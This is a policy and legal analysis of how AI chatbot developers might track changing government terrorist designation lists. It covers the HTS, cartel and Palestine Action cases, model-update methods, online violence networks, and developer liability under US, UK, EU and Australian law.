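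The researchers would need to ask each question several times, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and treat those repeats as one pair in the analysis. They should also hide the names from the people or software grading the answers, or the graders might judge a sentence about ISIS more harshly than the same sentence about an invented group. Invented names are also a problem because a model may assume the user is writing fiction. The peaceful and obscure organisations would help show whether a difference came from the listing or from the model's familiarity with a famous name.

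Names affected some results in the Oversight Board's study of political criticism and in the Christchurch Call Foundation's classifier test, but neither shows how often a different name would change a chatbot's answer about terrorism. Tech Against Terrorism could test this by adapting its benchmark, which already varies users' stated purposes while keeping the rest of the request the same.

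## Whose list is used, whom it omits and how a model keeps up with it

A test that changes only an organisation's name could include groups that some governments have listed and others have not. There are many such groups because the UN, the United States, Britain and the European Union use different criteria and revise their lists at different times. A developer that wanted its models to follow government lists would have to choose one or combine several, and then keep the models up to date.

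### Who decides, and by what test

| List | Who decides | Test | How a group leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN 1267 list | A committee of all 15 Security Council members, by consensus | Association with al-Qaeda or ISIS | The committee agrees to remove it |
| US Foreign Terrorist Organizations (FTOs) | The Secretary of State | A foreign organisation that engages in terrorism, or keeps the ability and intent to do so, and threatens US nationals or national security | The Secretary or Congress revokes the listing; the group can petition or go to court |
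| UK proscribed organisations | The Home Secretary, with Parliament's approval | Involvement in terrorism, if a ban is also proportionate | The group or an affected person applies, and can appeal against a refusal to a special commission; Parliament must approve the removal |
| The EU's own list | The member states' governments, unanimously | A prior decision against the group by a national authority, usually a court | Governments review entries at least every six months; the group can sue in the EU's courts |

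The American and British tests treat motive differently. The Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* (2025) explains that the Secretary of State can rely on either of two legal definitions, one that requires a political motive and another that lists violent acts, such as hijackings and assassinations, and gives little weight to motive. British law always requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, according to the government's guide, *Proscribed terrorist groups or organisations* (2025). A cartel that kills to protect its drug trade can therefore qualify in the United States but would probably fail the British test. The American list cannot include a purely domestic militia, because an FTO must be foreign.

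Al-Qaeda and ISIS are on the UN, American and British lists. The EU's own list leaves them out because the EU sanctions them under a separate regulation that copies the UN list. The lists overlap much less beyond those two groups and their affiliates. The UN list's narrow test excludes Hamas, Hezbollah and the Kurdistan Workers' Party. In 2025 the American list and the main British list each had 81 entries, but the entries differed. The United States had dropped the Greek group 17 November in 2015, the Abu Nidal Organisation in 2017 and Egypt's al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya in 2022, but Britain still listed all three in February 2025. Britain removed the Iranian opposition group Mujahedin-e Khalq in 2008 after losing in court, four years before the United States did.

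These differences could affect how a chatbot handles requests about Hezbollah. The United States has listed it since 1997 and Britain bans it too, while the EU lists only its military wing. In Lebanon it contests elections and has long held seats in parliament. A Lebanese voter might ask for a summary of its manifesto, or a party worker for a leaflet about electricity prices. Both are ordinary political requests, but under an American list the leaflet would count as support for terrorists.

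A developer that combines the lists still has to choose how. If it blocked every group on any list, it would apply the strictest government's designations to users everywhere. If it blocked only groups that the UN, the United States, Britain and the EU all sanction, it would block little besides al-Qaeda, ISIS and their affiliates. It could instead follow the law where each user lives, but it would need to know each user's location, and the same question would get different answers in London and Beirut.

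### Syria's rulers leave the lists

Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) grew out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, the al-Nusrah Front, and led the overthrow of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, then became Syria's president. The group's removal from the lists took more than a year. Notices from the US State Department (2025), the UN Security Council (2026) and the European Commission (2026), and a British ministerial statement in Hansard (2025), record most of the steps.

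| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 8 July 2025 | The US revokes the FTO designation |
| October 2025 | Britain removes HTS, which it had treated as another name for al-Qaeda |
| November 2025 | The Security Council removes al-Sharaa and his interior minister, but not HTS |
| 27 February 2026 | The UN committee removes HTS |
| 9 March 2026 | The EU deletes HTS from its copy of the UN list |
| 24 August 2026 | The US ends its remaining terrorist designation |

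The first American step was partial. A State Department spokesperson told Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, that HTS remained an alias of the al-Nusrah Front, which was still a Specially Designated Global Terrorist (SDGT). SDGT sanctions are separate from the FTO list. Because Meta puts every SDGT in its strictest tier, its published rules would have kept HTS there until the State Department ended that designation too, almost six months after the UN removed the group.

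The UN Security Council removed al-Sharaa from its list through a resolution that passed with 14 votes and a Chinese abstention, according to the United Nations (2025). The entry for his group, HTS, stayed for more than three months after that. Until the end it described HTS as a vehicle for al-Qaeda's affiliate, as a copy published by the Danish Business Authority (2026) shows. The committee removed the entry by consensus after the new Syrian authorities requested it, according to Arab News' *In major policy shift on Syria, UN Security Council lifts sanctions*.

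A model with training data ending in early 2025 would describe HTS as listed by the United States, Britain, the UN and the EU. That was correct then, but by September 2026 all four had removed it. If the developer had also trained the model to refuse help to listed groups, it might refuse to draft an aid worker's letter to a Syrian ministry. A refusal based on the name would have been too broad even while HTS was listed, because an American licence allowed dealings with it in its governing role, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). The model should write the letter, and if someone asks about the group's legal status, it should give the date of its information or look the answer up. The removals don't require it to play down what HTS did during the war.

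### Cartels become terrorist organisations

On 20 February 2025 the State Department designated six Mexican cartels and two transnational gangs as FTOs. It added gangs in Haiti and Ecuador later that year. It added two Brazilian organisations, Primeiro Comando da Capital and Comando Vermelho, on 5 June 2026, according to Milbank's *U.S. Government Imposes Terrorist Designations on Two Brazil-Based Criminal Organizations* (2026).

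A model trained before the United States put the Sinaloa Cartel on its terrorist list would describe the cartel as a criminal organisation and state that it is not listed. The description is still fair, but the outdated legal answer could seriously mislead a company that pays the cartel for protection and wants to know what laws it is breaking. The model should check the current list before it answers.

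The developer would have less reason to change how the model handles other requests about cartels. Mexican musicians have long written ballads about traffickers, some of them admiring. Once the cartels were listed, a rule against glorifying listed groups would have made a request for such a ballad a terrorism case, although neither the songs nor the cartels had changed. Vanda Felbab-Brown, who studies organised crime, argues that many of the usual distinctions between terrorist and criminal groups "haven't held for a long time", as quoted in Small Wars Journal's *July 2026 Issue of CTC Sentinel* (2026). On her view, the designations look less strange, and a developer had reason to apply the same rules to cartel recruitment and threats before February 2025.

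### Palestine Action and the courts

Palestine Action is a British group whose members break into arms companies it links to Israel and damage their equipment. In June 2025 activists entered a Royal Air Force base and caused about £7 million in damage to aircraft. The government announced in *Three groups to be proscribed* that it would ban Palestine Action, the Russian Imperial Movement and the Maniacs Murder Cult. All three bans took effect that July.

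In February 2026 the High Court ruled that the ban on Palestine Action was disproportionate. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 15 June and found the ban justified, though the judges accepted that the ban might deter law-abiding people from supporting the Palestinian cause. The Los Angeles Times' *U.K.'s ban on Palestine Action under terror legislation was lawful* (2026) reported that the ban had stayed in force throughout. *UK's top court greenlights appeal of Palestine Action ban* (Bir, 2026) reported that on 30 July the Supreme Court allowed the group's co-founder, Huda Ammori, to appeal. The court heard the case in November and had not ruled by 3 December.

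Ammori's lawyer told the Supreme Court that only three of Palestine Action's 385 actions met the legal definition of terrorism, and only because they damaged property. The government's lawyer replied that serious property damage can be terrorism without violence against people (The Times of Israel, *8 Palestine Action activists convicted over attack on UK defense company*, 2026). Hundreds of people face prosecution for showing support for the group, and Keenan and Smith's *Proscription, Proportion, and Palestine Action* (2026) explains that these charges fail if the ban was unlawful.

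This is the hardest of the three changes for a model to get right, because its answer depends on when its training data ended. A model with data up to May 2025 would have no record of the ban and might help a user in London design a placard supporting the group without warning that carrying it could be a crime. A model with data up to March 2026 might make a worse mistake by telling the same user that the courts had found the ban unlawful, when the ban was still in force and the ruling has since been overturned. A model should check the current position, explain that the case is undecided, and warn users in Britain about the risk. It can still set out the arguments for and against the ban, but it should refuse to help plan a break-in however the Supreme Court rules.

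On 26 August 2026 the US Treasury also sanctioned Palestine Action under Executive Order 13224, the authority for SDGT listings. In *Treasury Takes Action Against Violent Far-Left Terrorist Networks*, officials cited the British ban and said their action complemented it, although the ban was already before the UK Supreme Court. A developer that treated the two listings as independent judgements would partly be counting the British one twice. If the court quashes the ban, the American listing will stay until the Treasury removes it.

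### Ways of updating a model

The pace of change is also hard to plan for. The American government added no FTOs between December 2021 and February 2025, then added 14 in less than seven months. It listed Yemen's Houthi movement in January 2021, removed it four weeks later and listed it again in March 2025. The British government's page for its list, *Proscribed terrorist groups or organisations* (2013), had 37 logged updates between July 2013 and January 2026, or about three a year, though some only changed the wording.

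A developer has four main ways to pass on such a change.

| Method | Likely delay | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Further training or a new model | Weeks to months | What the model knows and what it tends to refuse |
| System prompt, the instructions a developer places before each conversation | Hours | What the model has in front of it when it answers |
| A classifier's written policy | Hours | Which prompts and answers the software blocks |
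| Live lookup | Seconds, once the source is current | The facts available for one answer |

Training is the slowest method and the hardest to reverse. GIFCT's working group on AI noted that safeguards built in before launch can be expensive and need complex, sensitive datasets. Training can also have side effects. In the XGUARD experiments, extra safety examples made one model much worse. Training data also includes years of articles that describe HTS as a terrorist group, and a few months of news about its removal may not outweigh them. If a developer had retrained a model to reflect the Houthis' 2021 listing, the retraining might well have finished after the listing ended.

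A developer can edit a system prompt quickly, but the model has to process it in every conversation, including those unrelated to terrorism. Together, the American and British lists had more than 170 entries in 2025, many with several aliases. A long list of terrorist names could also make the model respond too cautiously to harmless questions that mention one. The developer controls the system prompt only in its own products, so an update would not automatically reach a bank or school that had built a service on the same model.

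Classifiers that read a written policy, like the one the Christchurch Call Foundation tested, can screen for a newly listed group as soon as someone adds its name to the policy. They need extra computing for each message, and their errors block legitimate conversations. Editing the policy also does not update the chatbot's model, so a classifier could stop a fundraising appeal for Palestine Action while the chatbot still told users that the group was legal.

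Live lookup is best for questions about legal status, because the model can check the official list when someone asks. It adds a delay, and it fails if the model doesn't detect that a check is needed. Variant spellings also complicate lookup. The entry that the EU deleted in March 2026 gave at least three spellings of HTS's Arabic name, plus an English translation.

Search results may also be wrong. In December 2026 The Times of Israel wrote that the United States had designated Palestine Action as a foreign terrorist organisation (FTO), but JURIST's *US Treasury sanctions Palestine Action, two other groups over alleged terrorism ties* (2026) had explained in August that the Treasury's listing was legally distinct from an FTO designation. Old official documents are risky too. The British guide from February 2025 still gives HTS as another name for al-Qaeda. A developer would do better to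 connect the model to the governments' current lists than to rely on a general web search.

No developer appears to have disclosed whether or how a change in a government's list reaches its models. The nearest disclosure is Anthropic's account of its procedures after an attack, which deal with the attacker's name, not with designations. GIFCT's working group found that many companies struggle to keep pace with changing threats, so it would be unwise to assume that developers have solved this problem privately. The three changes since 2025 suggest that a developer can have the model look up an organisation's current legal status and train it on rules that seldom change, such as not writing recruitment material for violence.

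### Attackers and networks without an organisation

Even an up-to-date list would not have named the Christchurch attacker before March 2019, because he acted alone and no government had designated him. New Zealand designated him in September 2020, after his sentencing, but that will not help a developer recognise the next attacker.

Online networks devoted to violence for its own sake are even harder to list. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Beyond Extremism* (2026) describes two of the best known. The first, 764, is a shifting set of chat groups that emerged in 2021. Its members blackmail children into producing sexual images or harming themselves, and some have gone on to commit stabbings and plan mass attacks. Police in 28 countries arrested more than 200 people connected with it between 2020 and 2025. The other, the True Crime Community, is a fandom that celebrates mass killers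 whatever their beliefs. The institute connected it with at least 15 school shootings or foiled plots since January 2024.

Governments have begun to designate some of these networks. *Escape The Void* (Sivignon, 2026) reports that Canada listed 764 and the Maniac Murder Cult as terrorist entities in December 2025. Britain had already banned the Maniac Murder Cult, under a slightly different name, in the order that covered Palestine Action.

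The institute thinks platforms should not treat networks like 764 as a new kind of dangerous organisation. Members of 764 keep dozens or even hundreds of false identities and set up spare channels in advance, so they can regroup after a ban. They use swastikas and occult symbols more to look frightening than to express a belief, so a known group's logo is a poor guide to what they want. A filter for the name would also flag unrelated text, because 764 appears in many phone numbers and invoices.

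The institute compared the published guidelines of ten platforms in November 2025 with a list of harms these networks cause. All ten prohibited child sexual abuse material, but only Instagram explicitly covered swatting, which means making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's home. The institute concluded that existing rules covered most of the harms and that fragmented enforcement was the greater weakness.

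That conclusion is a little generous on mass violence, the harm closest to terrorism. The institute found that only X, Roblox and SoundCloud fully covered it. The rule on Tumblr, the True Crime Community's main platform, applied only when the target was a protected group, so it would not cover a student who wanted to shoot classmates at random. General bans on violence may fill some of these gaps. The institute reviewed written rules and did not measure how often platforms enforced them, and none of the ten platforms was primarily a chatbot.

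It recommends judging behaviour regardless of ideology, which supports output rules, but those rules would also be hard to apply to the True Crime Community. Its members rarely call for violence directly. They write sympathetic fiction about killers, and their discussions of Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a Black church in 2015, are more often about his haircut than his neo-Nazi beliefs. Many say on their profiles that they do not condone the crimes. If a chatbot wrote one of these fans a tender story about Roof, the story might promote nothing and name no listed group. The developer would have to consider how the user's requests changed over time, because a single story would reveal little.

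### What a list can add, and who adds it

Defenders of lists can reply that lists can cover more than organisations. The UN has always listed individuals, New Zealand listed the Christchurch attacker and Canada listed 764. In the action that covered Palestine Action, the US Treasury also listed two people and Autistici Inventati, an Italian collective that provides email and web hosting to left-wing groups. Companies have gone further. Meta designates attacks as events, and GIFCT creates labels for incidents. X has a policy on the perpetrators of violent attacks.

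British law also covers banned groups that change their names. Between 2010 and 2014 the government recognised nine further names for an Islamist group it had banned in 2006 as Al Ghurabaa and the Saved Sect. Prosecutors can also act against a group using an unrecognised name if they prove that it is for all practical purposes the same as the banned one. A court can examine the group's members and activities to decide this, whereas a chatbot usually has only the name the user typed.

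The reply shows that lists can cover much more than they used to, but it weakens the argument that a public authority decides who is on them. Governments tend to be slow to list. Canada listed 764 about four years after the network emerged, whereas Meta designated the Moscow concert hall attack the day it happened. A developer that wanted to respond within hours would have to make its own decision to add the attacker, or accept one made by GIFCT or another company. Tech Against Terrorism's argument about democratic legitimacy would not apply to that entry until a government confirmed it.

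Listing a network also leaves whoever applies the list to judge who belongs to it. Canada's government listed 764 as a terrorist entity, but a moderator or a model still has to determine whether a teenager who repeats its slogans is a member. The institute found that many participants are both victims and perpetrators, because the network coerces children into harming others. A developer that closed every account connected with 764 would cut off some of the children who most need help.

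## Whether the law turns on the name, the content or the help given

When a government lists a network such as 764, it restricts what people may do for the network, but it may not restrict what a chatbot writes about the network. Some terrorism laws depend on which organisation receives help, some on what a text encourages, and others on how far someone assisted an attack. Laws about helping named organisations give a developer the clearest reason to keep an entity list, but they apply far more to the developer's dealings with customers than to what its models write.

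### Helping a named organisation

An American developer's main concern is the federal ban on material support for Foreign Terrorist Organizations. Under the U.S. Code's *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations*, anyone who knowingly provides such support faces up to 20 years in prison, or life if someone dies as a result. The ban also applies to Americans abroad. The provider must know that the organisation is on the list or engages in terrorism, but does not have to want to help it commit violence.

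Material support means any property or service except medicine and religious materials. It includes expert advice and training, where training means teaching a specific skill rather than general knowledge. Teaching a Boko Haram unit to jump motorcycles over trenches would fit that definition, but an AI developer would commit the offence only if it knew who was being taught.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the ban could apply to peaceful help. American supporters of two listed groups, the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) in Turkey and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, wanted to teach PKK members to use international law and petition the United Nations, and to campaign on behalf of Kurds and Tamils. The Court held that the government could prohibit the teaching. The majority reasoned that a violent group could use legal skills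 as part of a wider strategy, or obtain relief money and spend it on attacks. The dissenters would have required proof that a defendant knew or intended that the support would assist terrorist acts.

The Court also said that people may praise a listed group and argue for its cause if they act independently. Their advocacy becomes a prohibited service when they coordinate it with the group or act under its direction. The Court did not decide how much coordination is enough, because the plaintiffs had described their campaigning plans too vaguely.

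The same leaflet can therefore be lawful speech or a service to terrorists, depending on who is behind the request, and a chatbot's developer rarely knows who that is. Often no employee has read the prompt. If a user mentions that an ISIS media officer wants the text, it is unsettled whether the company "knows" this, since courts usually judge what a company knows by what its employees know. Once a classifier flags the conversation and a reviewer reads it, prosecutors could prove the company's knowledge much more easily. Refusing to look is not a safe defence, because American courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge.

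Sanctions are stricter about mistakes, because the Treasury can fine a company that did not know it was dealing with a listed party. American companies may not provide services to anyone on the Treasury's SDGT list. The rules generally exempt publications and other informational material that already exists, but not material made to order, so the exemption is more useful to a company that hosts content than to one whose product writes something new for each customer. Governments could also restrict exports of AI models to keep them from terrorists, but Heath found no publicly documented case of the United States or an EU country doing so.

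British law restricts praise of banned groups more than American law does. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to invite support for a banned group, or to express a supportive opinion while reckless about whether the audience will be encouraged to support it. In the United States, the *Holder* ruling leaves people free to express such an opinion independently of the group.

These British offences need a human offender, so a bot cannot commit one, as noted by the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2022), an outside lawyer who scrutinises how the laws work. Jonathan Hall, who held the post until November 2026, later posed as an ordinary user of the chatbot site Character.AI. He concluded that it was hard to identify a person who could be legally responsible when a chatbot encouraged terrorism, according to LBC's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat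 AI chatbots* (2024).

A change in company law makes little difference to this. Since June 2026, UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) has made a company guilty of any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority, except for some conduct wholly abroad. Prosecutors would still have to find a senior manager with the required state of mind, which is unlikely when a chatbot answers millions of strangers.

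### Content rules and private conversations

The EU's regulation on terrorist content online, which has applied since June 2022, defines its subject mainly by what the material does. It covers material that:

- incites terrorist offences, including by glorifying terrorist acts, where this creates a danger that someone will commit one;
- solicits people to commit such offences or take part in a terrorist group;
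- gives instructions for making weapons or carrying out attacks;
- threatens a terrorist offence.

The regulation exempts material that people publish for education, journalism, art, research or the prevention of terrorism. It can apply even if the group is not on any list, although its preamble treats a listed group's authorship as an important factor. A host has one hour to remove material after receiving an order from a national authority.

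This duty applies only to services that store information at a user's request and disseminate it to the public. A chatbot may store a conversation but does not ordinarily show it to the public, so the regulation doesn't cover a leaflet that only one user can see. The regulation could apply if the user publishes the conversation through an open link on the developer's site, because the developer would then be acting much like a host. The developer could still argue that the user had not "provided" a text that the model wrote.

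Britain's Online Safety Act leaves a similar gap. According to *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) by Ofcom, which enforces the Act, a chatbot falls outside it if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot generate pornography. Ministers confirmed the gap in March 2026, writing in their *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that services which draw only on their underlying model and have no content-sharing features "remain unregulated" under the Act.

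The regime can therefore cover a model in one product but not in another. According to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, Ofcom decided in February 2026 not to investigate xAI over the standalone Grok app, but continued its investigation of the social network X.

The Online Safety Act covers a chatbot that searches the web, but it is unclear whether the Act's safety duties extend to text that the model composes. Those duties concern illegal content, which the Act defines by reference to criminal offences that people commit. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* questions whether the output of a chatbot that the provider controls triggers the duties at all. There is less doubt once a user posts the output on a social network, because Ofcom treats it like anything else the user posts.

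The Act's terrorism duties concern content, but the offences behind them include those tied to banned groups, so a British host has a legal reason to know which groups the government has banned. Under current law, a statement glorifying a past terrorist act generally counts as encouragement only if the audience could take the act as an example to follow now. A Lords amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill would have removed this safeguard for acts by banned groups, making a group's name matter more. The Home Office minister Sarah Jones opposed the amendment in April 2026 because it might capture legitimate political debate, as Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records. She added that Hall had strongly advised against removing the safeguard.

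### Britain's plans for chatbots

Peers also wanted to make developers criminally responsible for what their chatbots produce. An amendment moved in the Lords on 18 March 2026, recorded by Hansard, would have made it an offence to supply a chatbot that produced tactics or targets for terrorism, or language promoting it. Supplying a chatbot without first assessing this risk would have been a separate offence. The opening words did not limit the main offence to chatbots designed for terrorism. Read literally, they could have covered many of the models that later gave dangerous help in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark.

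According to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, the Lords approved a set of chatbot offences that day, but the government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act. Accounts of the outcome conflict. *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a summary by another law firm, Clyde & Co, says the final Act creates an offence for chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. Yet Ofcom mentioned no such offence when it summarised the position that November in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). It said that some chatbots were still outside the regime and that the government planned to give their providers duties on illegal harms.

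The Act certainly gives ministers the power to write those duties. UK Parliament's wording allows regulations to address both illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit or facilitate the most serious categories of offence. The second purpose is broader than regulating content, because it could include innocent-looking help with preparing an attack. The regulations could cover foreign services and let Ofcom issue notices about terrorist content to AI companies, as it can to platforms. Ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have put draft regulations before Parliament by then.

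Hall had suggested a narrower law against creating or possessing programs designed to stir up racial or religious hatred, as the John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI* reported. It would apply to someone who built a neo-Nazi chatbot, but not to the developer of a general assistant that sometimes failed to refuse. His report described the threat from generative AI as "purely theoretical" without more evidence of its use, according to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*. Researchers have since gathered cases and interviews that make that description out of date.

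### Australia's rules for generators

Australia's content rules are the only ones of the three written with generative AI in mind. An industry standard that took effect in December 2024 includes a category for "high impact" generative AI, which covers services that people could use to produce material that Australia's classification system would refuse or severely restrict. Providers in this category must assess and test for that risk and maintain safeguards against it. The standard applies to text as well as pictures, even if the user does not publish the result. A chatbot with weak safeguards fits the category more easily than one whose safeguards nearly always work.

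The standard covers what Australian law calls pro-terror material, meaning material that promotes or encourages a terrorist act, gives instructions for one, or directly praises one where there is a substantial risk that the praise might lead someone to commit one. This is an output rule because all three parts concern terrorist acts and none requires a listed organisation. A leaflet for an invented group could qualify as easily as one for ISIS, but a leaflet praising a listed group's hospitals without mentioning its attacks probably would not.

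### When general help becomes aiding terrorism

A developer might also face a lawsuit from the victims of an attack. American law lets victims sue anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism, but only if a designated Foreign Terrorist Organization committed, planned or authorised the attack. Victims of a lone attacker with no link to such a group can't sue under this law. The claim therefore depends on both the group's designation and how much the defendant helped.

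The Supreme Court set a high standard for proving that a company aided a terrorist attack in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed by an ISIS gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They argued that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and did too little to stop it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim, holding that aiding an attack requires conscious and culpable participation in it, and that the companies had offered ISIS the same service as everybody else. Their recommendation software matched users with content regardless of what it was. In June 2025 the Court relied on similar reasoning when it rejected Mexico's lawsuit against American gun makers over weapons that reached drug cartels.

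A chatbot developer can make the same argument, since it too offers a general service to the public. But the comparison is weaker when the model has written a recruitment speech or corrected a bomb design. The platforms were largely passive after ISIS supporters uploaded content, whereas a model composes its answer for each user. The Court also left room for liability where a company provides an ordinary service in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that supplying it to terrorists would make an attack foreseeable. Detailed help with explosives is closer to that description than a leaflet praising a terrorist group is.

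A separate law makes it a crime to provide material support knowing or intending that someone will use it to prepare or carry out a terrorist crime. The support need not involve a listed organisation, so the law could apply to help for a lone attacker. But an automated answer to a stranger would rarely involve that knowledge or intent.

### Whether Section 230 protects a model's words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives platforms another defence to civil claims. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. But anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider. On the most natural reading, that includes the developer of a model that composes a leaflet from a one-line request, so Section 230 would not protect the developer.

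Developers could reply that the model only follows the user's instructions. This is more convincing when someone pastes in a leaflet and asks for a translation than when the model generates the slogans. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 hearing that Section 230 would not protect AI-written polemics, but the Supreme Court decided that case without interpreting the statute. No appeals court appears to have settled the point since. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI's maker over her son's suicide to proceed. The judge declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment. The parties later agreed to settle.

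Where Section 230 does not protect a developer, victims must still prove every element of their claim to hold it liable. A developer that Section 230 does protect from civil claims could still be prosecuted for material support, because the section does not restrict federal criminal law.

Congress has not tried to answer these questions in the *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act*. The House passed the bill by voice vote on 19 November 2025, and the Senate sent it to a committee the next day (U.S. Congress, 2025). The House text makes the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for the annual threat assessment, whereas Heath described a version led by the Director of National Intelligence. Senators introduced their own bill on 11 June 2026. Either bill will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in January 2027.

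### An anonymous request for a leaflet

The differences between these laws are easiest to see in one request. An anonymous user asks a chatbot for a leaflet praising the courage of a group that all four jurisdictions have listed. The user mentions no connection with the group, and the leaflet does not call for violence.

| Place | The developer's duty in December 2026 | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
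| United States | No duty to refuse, unless the developer knows it is serving the group | How much coordination makes advocacy a service, and whether a company knows what only its model has read |
| United Kingdom | None under the Online Safety Act for a chatbot that uses only its model and has no sharing features; duties on illegal content if the chatbot is part of a regulated service | Whether those duties cover the model's own words, and what new regulations will require |
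| European Union | None under the terrorist content regulation while the conversation is private; removal within an hour of an order if the developer hosts the leaflet publicly | Whether the user "provided" text that the model wrote |
| Australia | A provider in the high-impact category must have safeguards against pro-terror material | Whether praise for the group also praises its attacks and creates a substantial risk of another |

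The user, by contrast, could commit a crime by handing out the leaflet in London, though an American acting independently would be free to hand it out in the United States. A British court could also convict a person who assisted that crime believing that the user would commit it, but when the help is an automated reply, there is no obvious person who held that belief.

Small changes to the request alter the legal outcome. If the user says that a commander has ordered 500 copies, the American developer may face material support liability, even if the leaflet is only about the group's clinics. If the user asks for a leaflet urging readers to copy the group's last bombing, it clearly meets Australia's definition, and would also meet the EU's if the developer hosted it publicly. In the United States, that leaflet would still not be material support if the user were independent of the group,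 and advocacy of violence is generally lawful there unless it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action.

The EU's AI Act is also aimed at AI developers. Heath notes that the EU's AI Office can demand access to models and impose large fines. But the Act has no separate risk category for terrorism, so the office has little basis for objecting to a single leaflet.

### Which parts of a service need a list

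The legal case for using an entity list is strongest in customer screening, because ignorance is not a complete defence under American sanctions law. Screening also reduces the risk of providing material support, although it would not have identified the anonymous user.

A developer whose chatbot lets users publish conversations, share files or search the web should know which groups Britain has banned and which the EU has listed, since both lists affect how the law treats particular material.

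The law gives much less support for using a list to decide what a model may write. In the United States, independent praise for a listed group is lawful, and the British and EU regimes do not yet cover most purely private conversations. Australia's standard covers some of them, but its test concerns terrorist acts. A group's name can still be a reason to review a conversation. If the reviewer finds evidence that the user works for the group, the developer would have to stop helping, even with ordinary tasks.

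A cautious company may nevertheless refuse to generate anything favourable about a listed group, because *Holder* left the meaning of coordination open and a refusal would harm the company far less than a criminal investigation. The First Amendment does not prevent this, because it restricts the American government and not private companies. But the policy would be the company's own choice, and the company could not truthfully tell users that American law required the refusal.
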